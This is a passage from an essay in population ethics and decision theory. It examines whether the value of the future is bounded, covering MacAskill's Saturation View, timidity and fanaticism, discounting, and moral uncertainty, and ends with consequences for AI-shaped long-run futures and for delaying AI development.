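A civilisation could face this choice in practice if digital minds are possible. It could search for the mind that produces the most welfare per unit of resources and then copy it as often as resources allow. According to total utilitarianism and most of its rivals, no other use of those resources would be better.

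MacAskill supports his preference for Variety with the choices people would make about their own lives. He thinks most people offered an extremely long life would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they could never get bored. Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's forum summary of the draft, doubts that anyone can really imagine repetition without boredom. If variety matters because people enjoy it, their welfare already includes that enjoyment, so we shouldn't count it twice. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* gives another explanation, that people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways.

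Both explanations are credible. Against them, MacAskill imagines a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has felt so far. The civilisation never produces it, because a slightly better moment takes the same resources and it produces only that one. He feels this as a tremendous loss, although nobody in that world misses anything. He accepts that the theory will probably do little to persuade people who don't share this kind of reaction.

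### How saturation works

The theory sorts experiences into types by their qualities, such as whether they involve joy or awe and what they are about. How good an experience is does not affect its type. Similar types lie close together, like hues on a colour wheel. The value of a world then takes three steps to calculate:

1. Each good experience adds *intensity* at its own type and at types within a limited distance. The better the experience, the more intensity it adds.
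2. A concave function φ converts the intensity at each type into *illumination*, which approaches 1 as intensity grows.
3. Each type has a cap, C, the most value it can contribute. We multiply its illumination by its cap and add up the results over all types.

Bad experiences go through the same steps separately, and we subtract their total. If I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience at type s, the value of a world is

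V = ∫ C(s)φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s)φ(I⁻(s)) ds

MacAskill illustrates this with a toy model of nine types in a three-by-three grid, each with a cap of 1. Experiences of the central type are barely good or barely bad, and add intensity only to their own cell. An experience of any other type divides its intensity equally between its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. The function φ is x/(x + 1).

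A type in the middle of one side of the grid reaches six cells, counting its own. If a world contains W units of welfare, all of this type, each of those cells has an intensity of W/6. The world's value is 6 × (W/6)/(W/6 + 1), or 6W/(W + 6), which stays below 6 however large W is. For a corner type, which reaches four cells, the limit is 4.

Suppose we divide the same welfare equally among the eight outer types. Each corner cell then has an intensity of 7W/96, each side cell has W/8, and the centre has 5W/24. All nine cells can approach full illumination, so the value can approach 9.

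| Total welfare | Copies of one side type | Eight types equally |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| Growing without limit | Approaches 6 | Approaches 9 |

Twenty units divided among the eight types are worth 6.04, which is more than any number of copies of a single type.

On the Saturation View, an exact or near-exact copy of an experience adds almost as much value as the original, and the value of further copies declines gradually. In a follow-up to Forethought's draft, MacAskill contrasts this with the idea that two identical experiences are really one. On that idea, a perfect copy adds nothing, but a copy in which some background object is a slightly different shade adds its full value, so the best future might consist of near-copies with trivial differences.

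### What makes the total finite

The ceiling requires that illumination have an upper limit at each type and that those limits have a finite sum over the whole space of types. That sum, 9 in the toy model, is then the most any possible world could be worth, so the theory satisfies the ceiling claim.

The preference for Variety doesn't establish even the first condition. If we replace x/(x + 1) with the logarithm of 1 + x, dividing 600 units among eight types is still better than concentrating them in one, but the value of copies grows without limit. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why MacAskill chose a hard ceiling rather than a logarithm. The draft's answer is the judgement that some rich and varied world is better than any number of copies of one life, however good. If this is right, the value of copies must have a limit.

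I can find no comparable judgement behind the second condition.

Suppose there are infinitely many types, each with its value capped at 1 and too dissimilar to affect one another's value. A civilisation could produce one unit of each type in turn, and every unit would add 0.5. Twice the resources would then produce twice the value, so the theory would be linear even though each type has a cap. If anything, a preference for variety is a reason to expect new types to keep adding value.

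The caps could shrink from one type to the next, but they would have to shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Caps of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, while caps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum.

MacAskill's independent argument is that there is only so much "evaluative terrain" to illuminate. The colour wheel illustrates this, since it contains infinitely many hues within a finite area. But larger minds may be capable of kinds of experience that smaller minds could never have, and the value of variety gives no reason to think that these kinds run out. Physics may limit the size of minds, but that supports only the physical claim. MacAskill also allows that the condition can be defended because it produces an attractive theory that avoids fanaticism, but anyone who accepts it on those grounds has adopted the ceiling for its results.

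*Eigenism* (2026), another recent proposal, leaves a similar gap. When several people share information, it divides the credit for that information equally among them. If M similar newcomers join N existing people, the newcomers' contribution depends on the fraction M/(N + M), which never exceeds 1. This limits the value of repetition, but it does not by itself limit how much value people with new information could add.

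MacAskill defends another feature of the theory, the limited variety of barely good experiences, partly by its results. In the toy model, these experiences occur only in the central cell, so a world containing nothing else has a value below 1 and cannot be better than a varied world of excellent lives. The model avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only because of this restriction. If barely good experiences could occur in every cell, enough of them would bring the value close to 9. Lammens considers the restriction ad hoc and thinks barely good lives could just as well be more diverse than excellent ones. MacAskill replies that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely good form. He also suggests treating the map of types "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". Cosmos Institute objects that a map calibrated to a theorist's intuitions will produce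 the results the theorist wants.

Even if the ceiling exists, it may be too high to support the small-share claim. MacAskill thinks that getting close to it would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, and imagines that it might take 10³⁶ copies of a single type to get halfway to the limit for that type. On these figures, getting halfway to the ceiling would take about 10⁶⁰ experiences. If a hundred billion people lived around every reachable star for a billion years, and each second of each life counted as one experience, the total would be about 3 × 10⁴⁹. Up to that total, the theory would be almost exactly linear.

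If a million copies of each type were enough, about 300 such solar systems could get halfway to the bound, provided they produced every type. The bound's practical effect depends on how many copies are enough, and the basic argument doesn't settle that number. The same is true of the constant that Spears and Stefánsson calibrate for variable-value theories. Size alone would not be enough, since MacAskill points out that a future full of joyful and diverse human-like lives could still miss most of the possible value if it contained no alien or AI forms of life.

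### Distant lives and saturated universes

Tarsney and Thomas showed that, under averaging, a large background population can change how we should rank our options. MacAskill argues that this dependence is weaker under the Saturation View, because distant lives affect the ranking only if they are similar to the lives we could create. If two populations illuminate no types in common, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. In the nine-cell model, two populations always illuminate some type in common, because every type reaches the centre, but he expects each experience in the full theory to reach only a tiny part of the landscape.

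For example, suppose we can add two units of welfare of one type or one unit of another, and the types are too dissimilar for the amount of one to affect the value of adding the other. In an otherwise empty universe, the first option is better because it adds 0.67 in value, while the second adds 0.50. If aliens have already produced four units of the first type, two more add only 0.06, so the second option is better. Alien welfare of a third type, dissimilar to both, would not affect the comparison.

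Tobias Häberli, another commenter on Forethought's forum summary, objects that this reassurance fails once the numbers are large. The Repugnant Conclusion also concerns very large populations, so defenders of a theory designed to avoid it can't dismiss the theory's problems with such populations as unusual. He adds that the value of what we do would depend on whether distant aliens have similar experiences, which we probably cannot know.

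The dependence can be extreme. When a type already has a large intensity X, one more unit adds about 1/X² in value. One more unit is therefore worth about a million times as much when its type has a thousand units elsewhere as when it has a million. In a vast universe where every type is common, our priorities would depend mainly on which joys are scarcest among beings we will never observe.

MacAskill also suggests a function that stays nearly linear until it gets close to its limit:

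φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k)

With k at 10, this makes the theory behave more like total utilitarianism in small worlds, but in saturated worlds it worsens the dependence on how common each type already is. If one type is already twice as common as another in a saturated world, an extra unit of it is worth about 1/2,000 as much as an extra unit of the other, compared with 1/4 under x/(x + 1).

The theory at first seems to handle infinite worlds well. On this theory, every world has a finite value, even one with infinite happiness and infinite suffering, and the order in which we count people makes no difference. If a universe contains infinitely many copies of one happy life, adding a few very different happy lives improves it.

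But in an infinite universe with enough variety, every type of experience probably occurs infinitely often. Every type is then fully illuminated, and nothing we do can change the total. The draft concedes that we may well live in such a universe.

MacAskill leans towards solving this with hyperreal numbers, so that helping someone still improves the world by an infinitely small amount. Each world's value is still an ordinary number, and the hyperreals only break ties between worlds whose ordinary values are equal.

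In a saturated universe, however, every choice we face is a tie of this kind. Comparing infinite quantities can require an ultrafilter, a rule that determines which infinite sets of places count as most of them. MacAskill would treat a comparison as determinate only if every ultrafilter yields the same result. Adding a happy life meets this condition, but a choice between two types of life may not, because it can depend on which of two infinite intensities is greater. He says that the theory confines such indeterminacy to tie-breaks, but this restriction excludes none of our choices in a saturated universe.

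The tie-breaks also lose all influence when people are uncertain, because an infinitely small gain is worth less than any ordinary chance of an ordinary gain. Suppose someone is almost sure that the universe is saturated, but thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that it is nearly empty. If her options differ in value in the nearly empty universe, that possibility determines what she should do.

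### Who benefits from variety

Elliott Thornley, in a comment on Forethought's newsletter, finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better than Variety, because moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes someone's life worse and nobody's life better. We could tell the person who is worse off that the universe has become more varied, but even the person who chose Variety wouldn't care about that after going to live there.

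This assumes that the same people exist in both worlds. If they were different people, no particular person would be worse off in Variety. But MacAskill can't answer the objection by supposing different people, because his theory can favour variety even when the same people exist in both.

In his follow-up to Forethought's draft, he replies that Variety is better because of the pattern of value in the world, not because it is better for each person. He adds that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond their effects on welfare. It would, but people who think only welfare matters already accept that implication.

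MacAskill's other reply returns to choices within a life. Someone who chooses varied experiences over endless repetition of the best one makes some moments worse than they could have been. No one can legitimately complain on behalf of those moments, because the life as a whole is better. MacAskill suggests that we could similarly regard all beings as parts of one collective person. The difficulty is that nobody lives through all the lives in Variety in the way that one person lives through the whole of a varied life.

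The draft speculates about a way to narrow this difference. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness. If these don't require a causal link, a near-copy of you in a distant galaxy might be, to some degree, a continuation of you. Similarity would then matter morally, independently of the theory's results, and a copy might add less for the same reason that repetition adds less within a life. This would help explain the limit on copies but would not show that the number of types is limited.

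### When more suffering hardly matters

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his theory comes from worlds with a great deal of suffering. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, extra suffering barely matters once enough similar suffering exists. Suppose one cell has a million units of suffering. Adding a trillion more to that cell lowers the world's value by less than 0.000001. Adding one barely good experience, with welfare 0.001, to a cell with no happiness yet raises the world's value by about 0.001. Adding both the suffering and the good experience therefore makes the world better. As Häberli points out, torture is no less bad for its victim because others have suffered in the same way.

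A newsletter reader gives a similar case involving happiness. If many people have already enjoyed a certain kind of bliss, giving one person the first M&M anyone has ever eaten could be better than giving that bliss to infinitely many people whose lives are not worth living.

One way to prevent additional suffering from eventually counting for little is to add up suffering without a cap. But a tiny chance of enough suffering could then outweigh a near-certainty of utopia, as it can under the exponential function 1 − e^(−x). MacAskill also considers a lower bound on value that is much further from zero than the upper bound. Some amounts of varied suffering would then be too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh, but further similar suffering would still eventually count for little.

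He replies that any theory with a floor has a similar problem if it ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains enormous suffering. An act would create one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is not. If value has a floor, the added suffering can lower it so little that the gamble is worth taking. Rival bounded theories therefore share the problem, but that doesn't make it easier to accept.

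MacAskill would reduce the problem by having saturation begin only at astronomical numbers, which also moves the theory closer to total utilitarianism. He is less sure whether a variety of tortures is worse than the same torture repeated. For those who think it isn't, he suggests treating all suffering as a single type. But then any kind of suffering would make every other kind count for less, even if the victims' experiences weren't similar.

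## Which bounds are principled and which are ad hoc

Most attempts to bound the value of the future are meant at least partly to avoid fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a vast enough good is better than any certain good. That motive is reasonable, but a bound with no other support looks ad hoc, and avoiding fanaticism also creates problems.

### Fifty thousand trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) ask you to imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999 and nothing otherwise. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth accepting. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰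 happy years that pays out with a probability of about 2 in 10²², so you will almost certainly get no extra life.

If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. The same argument works for lives saved or created, and for any starting payoff and any final probability above zero, so its general conclusion is fanaticism. Total utilitarianism combined with expected value goes further. In an example from Forethought's draft on the Saturation View, it implies that a guaranteed billion galaxies of bliss is worse than a gamble that almost always produces a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering, but has a 0.00001% chance of something good enough.

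There are three ways to respond. We can accept fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. We can be timid and refuse some trade because no payoff, however large, would make up for a slight fall in its probability. Or we can deny that "better than" is transitive, an option that Beckstead and Thomas mostly set aside. This third response wouldn't establish a ceiling, because the scale that Moorhouse and MacAskill build from gambles requires transitivity.

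For anyone who ranks gambles by expected value, being timid about a good is equivalent to putting an upper limit on its value. Suppose x more happy years are worth x/(x + 100), and each trade multiplies the years a ticket offers by ten but reduces the chance of getting them by 0.1%. A trade is then worth accepting only if the current ticket offers fewer than 89,900 years. Someone who starts with one certain year should accept five trades, which give her a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, and refuse the sixth. At that point, no number of extra years would justify another 0.1% reduction in her chance.

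### The costs of refusing a trade

It seems wrong to turn down ten times as much at almost the same odds. Beckstead and Thomas derive several further costs of timidity, and the ceiling makes some of them vivid. Suppose that ten billion happy years already come very close to the ceiling, and compare two gambles on a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ happy years | One hour of misery |
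| B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | One hour and one second of misery |

A is better if the ceiling is close enough, because one more second of misery then outweighs almost 10⁸⁰ happy years.

Another of their cases is a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. We could change the prize so that a win saves 10,000 people, but with a 1% chance that the rescue mechanism fails and saves only 999. We could change it again to save 100,000 people, or 998 if the mechanism fails. Each change makes the likely prize ten times larger and has only a 0.1% chance of losing a life. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original raffle, in which case it must also imply that at least one of the changes is not an improvement.

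Timidity also gives remote populations a more extreme influence than they had in the Egyptology objection. Suppose that value is T/(T + 1), where T is total welfare, and that another galaxy is equally likely to be empty or to contain 10¹³ units of welfare. One option has a 5 in 10¹³ chance of creating 10¹³ units here, but only if the other galaxy is empty. A second option has a 50% chance of creating 10²⁵ units, but only if the other galaxy is full. The second option creates a trillion times as much welfare with a trillion times the probability, yet it is worth only a tenth as much.

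Timidity doesn't rule out long shots either. In a utopia with good historical records, there might be a tiny chance that an earlier generation falsified them to hide a terrible past. If the records are right, the world's value is already so close to the upper bound that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. An action that helps a few people only if the records are false could then be better than one that helps everyone alive if they are right.

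Avoiding fanaticism about suffering also requires a floor on value, which Beckstead and Thomas find even harder to accept than a ceiling.

How much a ceiling helps depends on how high it is. Suppose we can either keep a certain outcome or gamble it for something better at the risk of extinction, which has a value of 0. Keeping it is better whenever the gamble's chance of success is lower than the certain outcome's share of the maximum value. If one flourishing solar system is worth 80% of the maximum, no gamble with less than an 80% chance of success can beat it. If it is worth one part in 10²², even a gamble at the devil's final odds of about 2 in 10²² can beat it when the prize is close to the ceiling. A high ceiling avoids fanaticism as philosophers define it but still makes many gambles that people find absurd worth taking. A low ceiling rules out those gambles, but it also makes the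 extra second of misery decisive in much more ordinary choices.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism. In his main example, someone can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Most people think the malaria charity is the better choice.

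Wilkinson doubts that we should trust this reaction, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes weaken the intuition against fanaticism, but the case for the devil's trades also relies on intuitions about quantities nobody can grasp, such as the difference between 10⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ happy years and ten times as many.

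Wilkinson also appeals to *scale independence*, the principle that the ranking of two gambles doesn't change if we multiply all their payoffs by the same positive number. Bounded functions violate it. With T/(T + k), a certain total of k is better than a coin toss between nothing and 4k, but if we divide the payoffs by ten, the coin toss is better, by 0.143 to 0.091. A theory that keeps scale independence but rejects fanaticism must instead accept that there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no payoff at the lower one, however large, is better than any positive payoff at the higher one, however small.

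This dilemma assumes total utilitarianism. Someone who thinks value itself has a ceiling rejects that assumption and can say that multiplying the payoffs changes the choice. The dilemma is more serious for people who think value is unbounded but use a bounded function to make decisions.

Wilkinson's Indology objection concerns someone who doesn't know how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. If her uncertainty takes the right form, stochastic dominance implies that a long shot is better than a safe option, even though nothing she could learn about the Indus Valley would make her rank the long shot as better. She therefore can't now adopt the conclusion that she knows years of research would lead her to.

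The objection doesn't apply to someone who maximises the expected value of a bounded function, because if the long shot is no better under any hypothesis about the Indus Valley, it cannot be better on average. But the facts about the Indus Valley can change her ranking, so she faces the Egyptology objection instead.

Fanaticism also has serious problems. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone maximizing expected value should therefore give up any prize they have just won to play again. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every fanatical theory, whether or not it uses expected value. On any such theory, either the gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes, or an option can fail to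 be at least as good as another even though it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

They also show that fanaticism leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs. Suppose our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and have to divide their resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to create infinite value. If they were fanatical, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, and continue until they were completely certain that it would fail.

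Both timidity and fanaticism therefore have implications that are very hard to accept. These implications make it reasonable to look for a bound, but they don't show that one exists.

### Four tests

A bound is ad hoc to the extent that the only reason to accept it, or to accept its details, is that it avoids an unwelcome conclusion. This is a matter of degree, and an ad hoc bound could still turn out to be right. Four tests help to tell how ad hoc a proposal is:

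- *Support:* is there a reason to accept it apart from the conclusion it avoids?
- *Coverage:* does it bound value over all possible outcomes, as avoiding fanaticism requires?
- *Stability:* does its verdict survive a change of clock, boundary or unit of counting?
- *Location:* does anything other than convenience fix where the ceiling lies?

| Move | Support | Coverage | Stability | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
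| Exponential time discounting | Some, but mainly for choices and duties | No, welfare at a single date is unlimited | No, Earth's clock and a traveller's disagree | There is no ceiling to locate |
| Cap on each region | Very little | No, the number of regions is unlimited | No, there is no unique set of regions | Nothing fixes it |
| Cap on the difference we make | A wish for meaning, which concerns choices | Yes for the difference, no for the universe | No, it depends on who "we" are | Nothing fixes it |
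| Cap on the universe's total welfare | An analogy with paintings | Yes | Yes, if total welfare is finite | Nothing fixes it |
| Averaging across lives | Yes, from judgements about quality and numbers | Only if each life has a maximum | No, averaging over lives and over years can disagree | The maximum for one life, if there is one |
| Variable-value theories | Yes, as for averaging | Only if each life has a maximum | No, as for averaging | Judgements about cases, which don't settle on one constant |
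| Saturation View | Yes for the limit on copies, little for the limit on types | Only if the caps on all types have a finite sum | Yes for clocks and boundaries, no for units | Nothing fixes it yet |

The table omits the rule of ignoring whatever we cannot affect, since on its own that rule sets no bound.

Several of these proposals have good independent support, but usually for a part of the theory that doesn't bound value. Rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion is a reason to average across lives, but not to limit how good one life can be. Valuing variety is a reason to limit the value of copies, but not the number of types. In both cases, bounding value requires a further assumption that has much less support.

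We can test a bound's coverage by asking whether the devil could get around it by changing his offer. Someone who discounts her own future years at 1% accepts his first three trades and refuses the fourth, because 1,000 years already give her nearly all the value of an endless life. But discounting would give her no reason to stop if he instead offered ever larger numbers of happy people this year. Averaging blocks offers of extra people at the same level of welfare, but it doesn't block his original offer of more years unless the value of a single life has a maximum. If each region has its own cap, the devil can offer more regions.

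Only a cap on the value of the whole universe, or on the value of the difference we make, stops Pascal's mugger from offering ever larger payoffs. Physical limits would not stop him, because our physics might be wrong and he needs only a small probability that it is.

Even theories that don't depend on time or regional boundaries have trouble choosing a unit to count. MacAskill leans towards applying saturation to experiences, not whole lives. If it applied to lives, it could be better to help people whose lives are very unusual than to give a larger benefit to worse-off people whose lives are more typical. But applying it to experiences implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which each life contains great joy and great suffering that almost cancel out. MacAskill doesn't find this version repugnant, but others may, and for them neither unit gives the right results.

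A cap on the universe's total welfare is stable, because a finite total stays the same however we date events, draw regions or divide experiences into lives. But the cap doesn't have much support despite this stability.

The most important weakness is in how these proposals set the position of the ceiling, because that position determines which gambles are worth taking. Averaging at least makes it depend on how good one life can be, a question that has a possible answer. For most of the other proposals, people could choose a constant that makes one solar system worth 0.8 of the maximum or one that makes it worth 10⁻²², and the reasons for the proposal give no basis for deciding which is right.

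Averaging and the Saturation View are the most principled of these proposals, although both need an extra assumption to yield an upper bound. The regional cap is the most ad hoc. It has almost no independent support, and convenience doesn't justify adopting it because it doesn't provide the needed bound.

### Is fitting our judgements a good enough reason?

Defenders of a bound could reply that these tests are too strict. Philosophers often support principles by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they agree. The judgement that fanaticism is absurd then counts as evidence for a theory that avoids it. MacAskill appeals to this method when he restricts the variety of barely good lives. Scientists also measure many physical constants that they cannot derive, so perhaps we could find where a ceiling lies by asking which gambles seem acceptable.

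Avoiding fanaticism is a legitimate reason to bound value, but it doesn't favour bounds over other ways of avoiding fanaticism, including views on which value has no ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas describe one such view, *tail discounting*, which ignores the most extreme outcomes of a gamble except to break ties. But if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough payoff still beats any certain good. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is also no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Someone could instead keep a linear theory of value and add a moral rule against imposing reckless gambles.

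Reflective equilibrium also has to take account of our judgements about the coin toss, the raffle and the ancient Egyptians. These judgements count against a low ceiling on value, just as our judgement about the devil's final ticket counts against having no ceiling.

A theory gains more support when it fits judgements it was not designed to fit. MacAskill argues that the Saturation View does this, because the structure he introduced to explain the value of variety also helps with the Repugnant Conclusion, fanaticism and infinite worlds. Some rival theories of infinite worlds, by contrast, bring in facts about space and time only to deal with the infinite case. The Saturation View's wider fit is an advantage, but part of it comes from adjustments MacAskill makes along the way, including the finite limit on types.

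He also claims that his theory gives a principled place to stop trading with the devil. The trades should stop once ten times as much welfare could come only from near-copies of experiences that are already abundant. This is a better reason to stop than x/(x + 100) provides, because new kinds of experience have run out. But if there is no limit to the possible kinds of experience, the devil can always offer new ones, and the theory no longer gives a reason to stop.

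### Uncertainty about the discount rate

Few people are certain that any of these theories is correct. Suppose someone has 90% credence in a pure discount rate of 1% a year and 10% credence in a rate of zero. If she averages the two discount functions, welfare t years from now has a weight of

0.9e^(−0.01t) + 0.1

| Years from now | Average weight | Annual discount rate implied at that date |
|---|---|---|
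| 0 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.77% |
| 500 | 0.106 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0.10004 | 0.0004% |

Her uncertainty keeps the weight from falling below 0.10. Lloyd's theory of duties also produces a positive floor, and in both cases value becomes linear over long horizons. For a constant flow of one unit of welfare a year, the 1% theory contributes at most 90 units to the average. The zero-rate theory contributes that much within 900 years, and after a million years it accounts for 99.9% of the total. Even at a credence of one in a million, the zero-rate theory would overtake the 1% theory after about 100 million years.

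The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result in 1998 for the rate at which we should discount future consumption. He averaged the possible discount factors and found that the effective rate falls over time towards the lowest possible rate. For example, if rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely, the effective rate for a benefit 200 years away is about 1.35%. In 2001 he applied the method to the opinions of 2,160 economists.

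Greaves describes a puzzle that Christian Gollier raised about this method in 2004. If we compare projects by their expected value at the future date instead of today, the effective rate rises towards the highest possible rate. In the same example it would be about 4.65%. Greaves reports a broad consensus that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, though economists still disagree about the reasons and the exact conditions. Later work mostly considers uncertainty about facts such as economic growth. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues maintained that uncertainty about values needs a different approach, but Greaves notes that they gave no argument and proposed no alternative.

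### When theories share no common unit

We get a floor of 0.10 if we assume that a unit of welfare today has the same value under both theories. If we instead assume this about a unit of welfare 1,000 years from now, welfare today is worth about 22,000 times as much under the 1% theory as under the zero-rate theory. Averaged across the theories, welfare in 1,000 years then has only about 0.00005 times the weight of welfare today, and the weight levels off at a new floor of about 0.000005. That is lower by a factor of nearly 20,000 but still above zero, so the total value of an endless future is still infinite.

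For a finite future, the choice of unit can matter even more. Suppose someone has 90% credence in a capped theory that gives one flourishing solar system 0.8 of the best feasible value, and 10% credence in total utilitarianism. If the two theories agree on the value of the best feasible future, the solar system has 0.72 of that value in expectation. If they agree on the value of the solar system instead, it has about one part in 10²¹ of the best feasible future's expected value. For this person, the small-share claim could be true or false depending on the unit, but the ceiling claim is false in both cases.

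Beckstead and Thomas derive this last result without first assuming that the theories share a unit. They assume that each theory, like the person herself, ranks gambles by the expected value of some function. They also assume that she prefers one option to another if every theory she takes seriously ranks the first at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. A theorem of Harsanyi's then implies that her function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with every weight positive. If any theory's function is unbounded, so is hers, however little credence she gives that theory.

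She could avoid this by following only the theory she has most credence in. With 90% credence in a 1% discount rate and 10% in a zero rate, she would ignore the zero rate. But the result depends on how we count theories. If we divide the 90% equally among ten positive rates, each has 9%, and she would follow the zero rate instead.

Another approach rescales the theories in every choice so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on every theory. In a choice between two options, the agent then picks the one favoured by theories with more total credence, so splitting a theory into variants makes no difference. But the relative weights of the theories now depend on which options are available. The agent's choices therefore no longer maximise any single function of outcomes, so there is no such function to bound.

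Beckstead and Thomas's argument also weakens the main motive for a bound, which is to prevent fanaticism. For someone who treats uncertainty about values in the standard way, adopting a bounded theory prevents fanaticism only if she gives no credence to unbounded ones, and the problems with timidity make that certainty hard to justify. Ignoring tiny probabilities could prevent fanaticism, despite the faults of tail discounting, but it would stop the devil's trades even if value were unbounded, so a bound would not be needed for this purpose.

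## Consequences for long-run futures shaped by AI

Advanced AI could make these disagreements about value matter in practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if AI drives explosive industrial growth, people could begin settling other star systems within years or decades. The first settlers might then take control of nearly all the resources that will ever be within reach. Whether they discount, sum or average value partly determines what they should do with those resources and how much risk is worth taking to get them.

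### A civilisation that discounts at 2%

Moorhouse and MacAskill think choosing the wrong discount rate is one of the mistakes that could make a future society lose most of its potential. They compare two views in the year 2100 that agree about how good each year is. One weights all years equally for the next million years, and the other gives each year 2% less weight than the year before. An option would make one year better by some amount and every year from 2250 onwards worse by half that amount.

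If all years count equally, the option gains one unit and loses about 500,000. On the discounting view, the losses add up to

0.5 × 0.98¹⁵⁰ / 0.02 ≈ 1.21

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the discounting view would approve of the option. At a discount rate of exactly 2%, the option narrowly fails, because the discounted losses come to 1.21 units, more than the one unit gained, but it passes if the losses start in 2261.

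A few such trades could eliminate almost all of the future's value. If each year would otherwise be worth one unit, two trades whose losses begin in 2261 would leave nothing of value after that date. Someone who holds the discounting view would accept both. If years are weighted equally, the two trades would reduce the future's value from a million units to 163.

### Waiting for a colder universe

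Running computers early instead of late might be a real trade of this kind. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) starts from the fact that erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Advanced computers could perform most operations without erasing bits, but they would still have to erase some to correct errors. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled enough for the same energy to erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. A civilisation that wanted to run as many minds as possible might therefore gather resources and then hibernate.

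A 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is equivalent to growth of about 5% per billion years, so waiting isn't worthwhile for a civilisation that discounts at any higher rate. A discount rate of 1% per million years is about 200 times too high.

Sandberg and colleagues reply that hibernation could make the wait feel like an instant. A civilisation that discounted by experienced time would then lose almost nothing by waiting. As with fast spaceships, the loss depends on which clock the discount function uses.

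In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) dispute the physics behind the hypothesis. They argue that computers don't have to release their waste heat into the background radiation. Any two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasure of bits until their temperatures are equal, and the universe today is full of matter far from equilibrium. A civilisation could use that matter now without giving up any later computation. Waiting would help only after it had taken control of all the matter within reach and brought it to equilibrium. If Bennett and colleagues are right, a patient civilisation has reason to gather matter quickly but no reason yet to hibernate.

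### Fixing a rate early

A discount rate could become permanent if a civilisation adopts it before spreading through space. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that decisions made before colonists leave could bind their colonies even after the colonies lose contact with one another. If later welfare matters as much as present welfare, fixing a rate of 2% could irrecoverably use up resources. Fixing a rate of zero is also risky because, if discounting is correct, a plan that postpones most welfare for a trillion years wastes almost all the value it could have achieved.

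A civilisation that is unsure which theory of value is right could leave room for several in its plans, as Sandberg and colleagues recommend when plans would be hard to renegotiate. It could also let people with different discount rates trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) lists differences in time preference among the likely reasons for trade in a technologically advanced society. To a group that discounts welfare at 2% a year, an endless constant flow of welfare starting in 2261 is worth less than two years of the same flow in 2100. A more patient group could therefore buy that group's entire share from 2261 onward in exchange for two years' worth of welfare in 2100.

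Patient people also tend to save more, so they might gradually come to control most resources. However, Forethought points out that this may happen too slowly to matter if people make the most important decisions soon after AI transforms the economy.

### Delay and extinction

A more immediate choice is whether to slow down AI development to make it safer. Suppose a one-year delay would postpone the whole future by a year but make extinction less likely. On Ord's figures, the delay would put about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach. On undiscounted total utilitarianism, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than about one part in seven billion. At a discount rate of 1%, postponing the future by a year reduces its value by 1%, so the delay has to raise the chance of survival by about 1%, for example from 90% to 90.9%.

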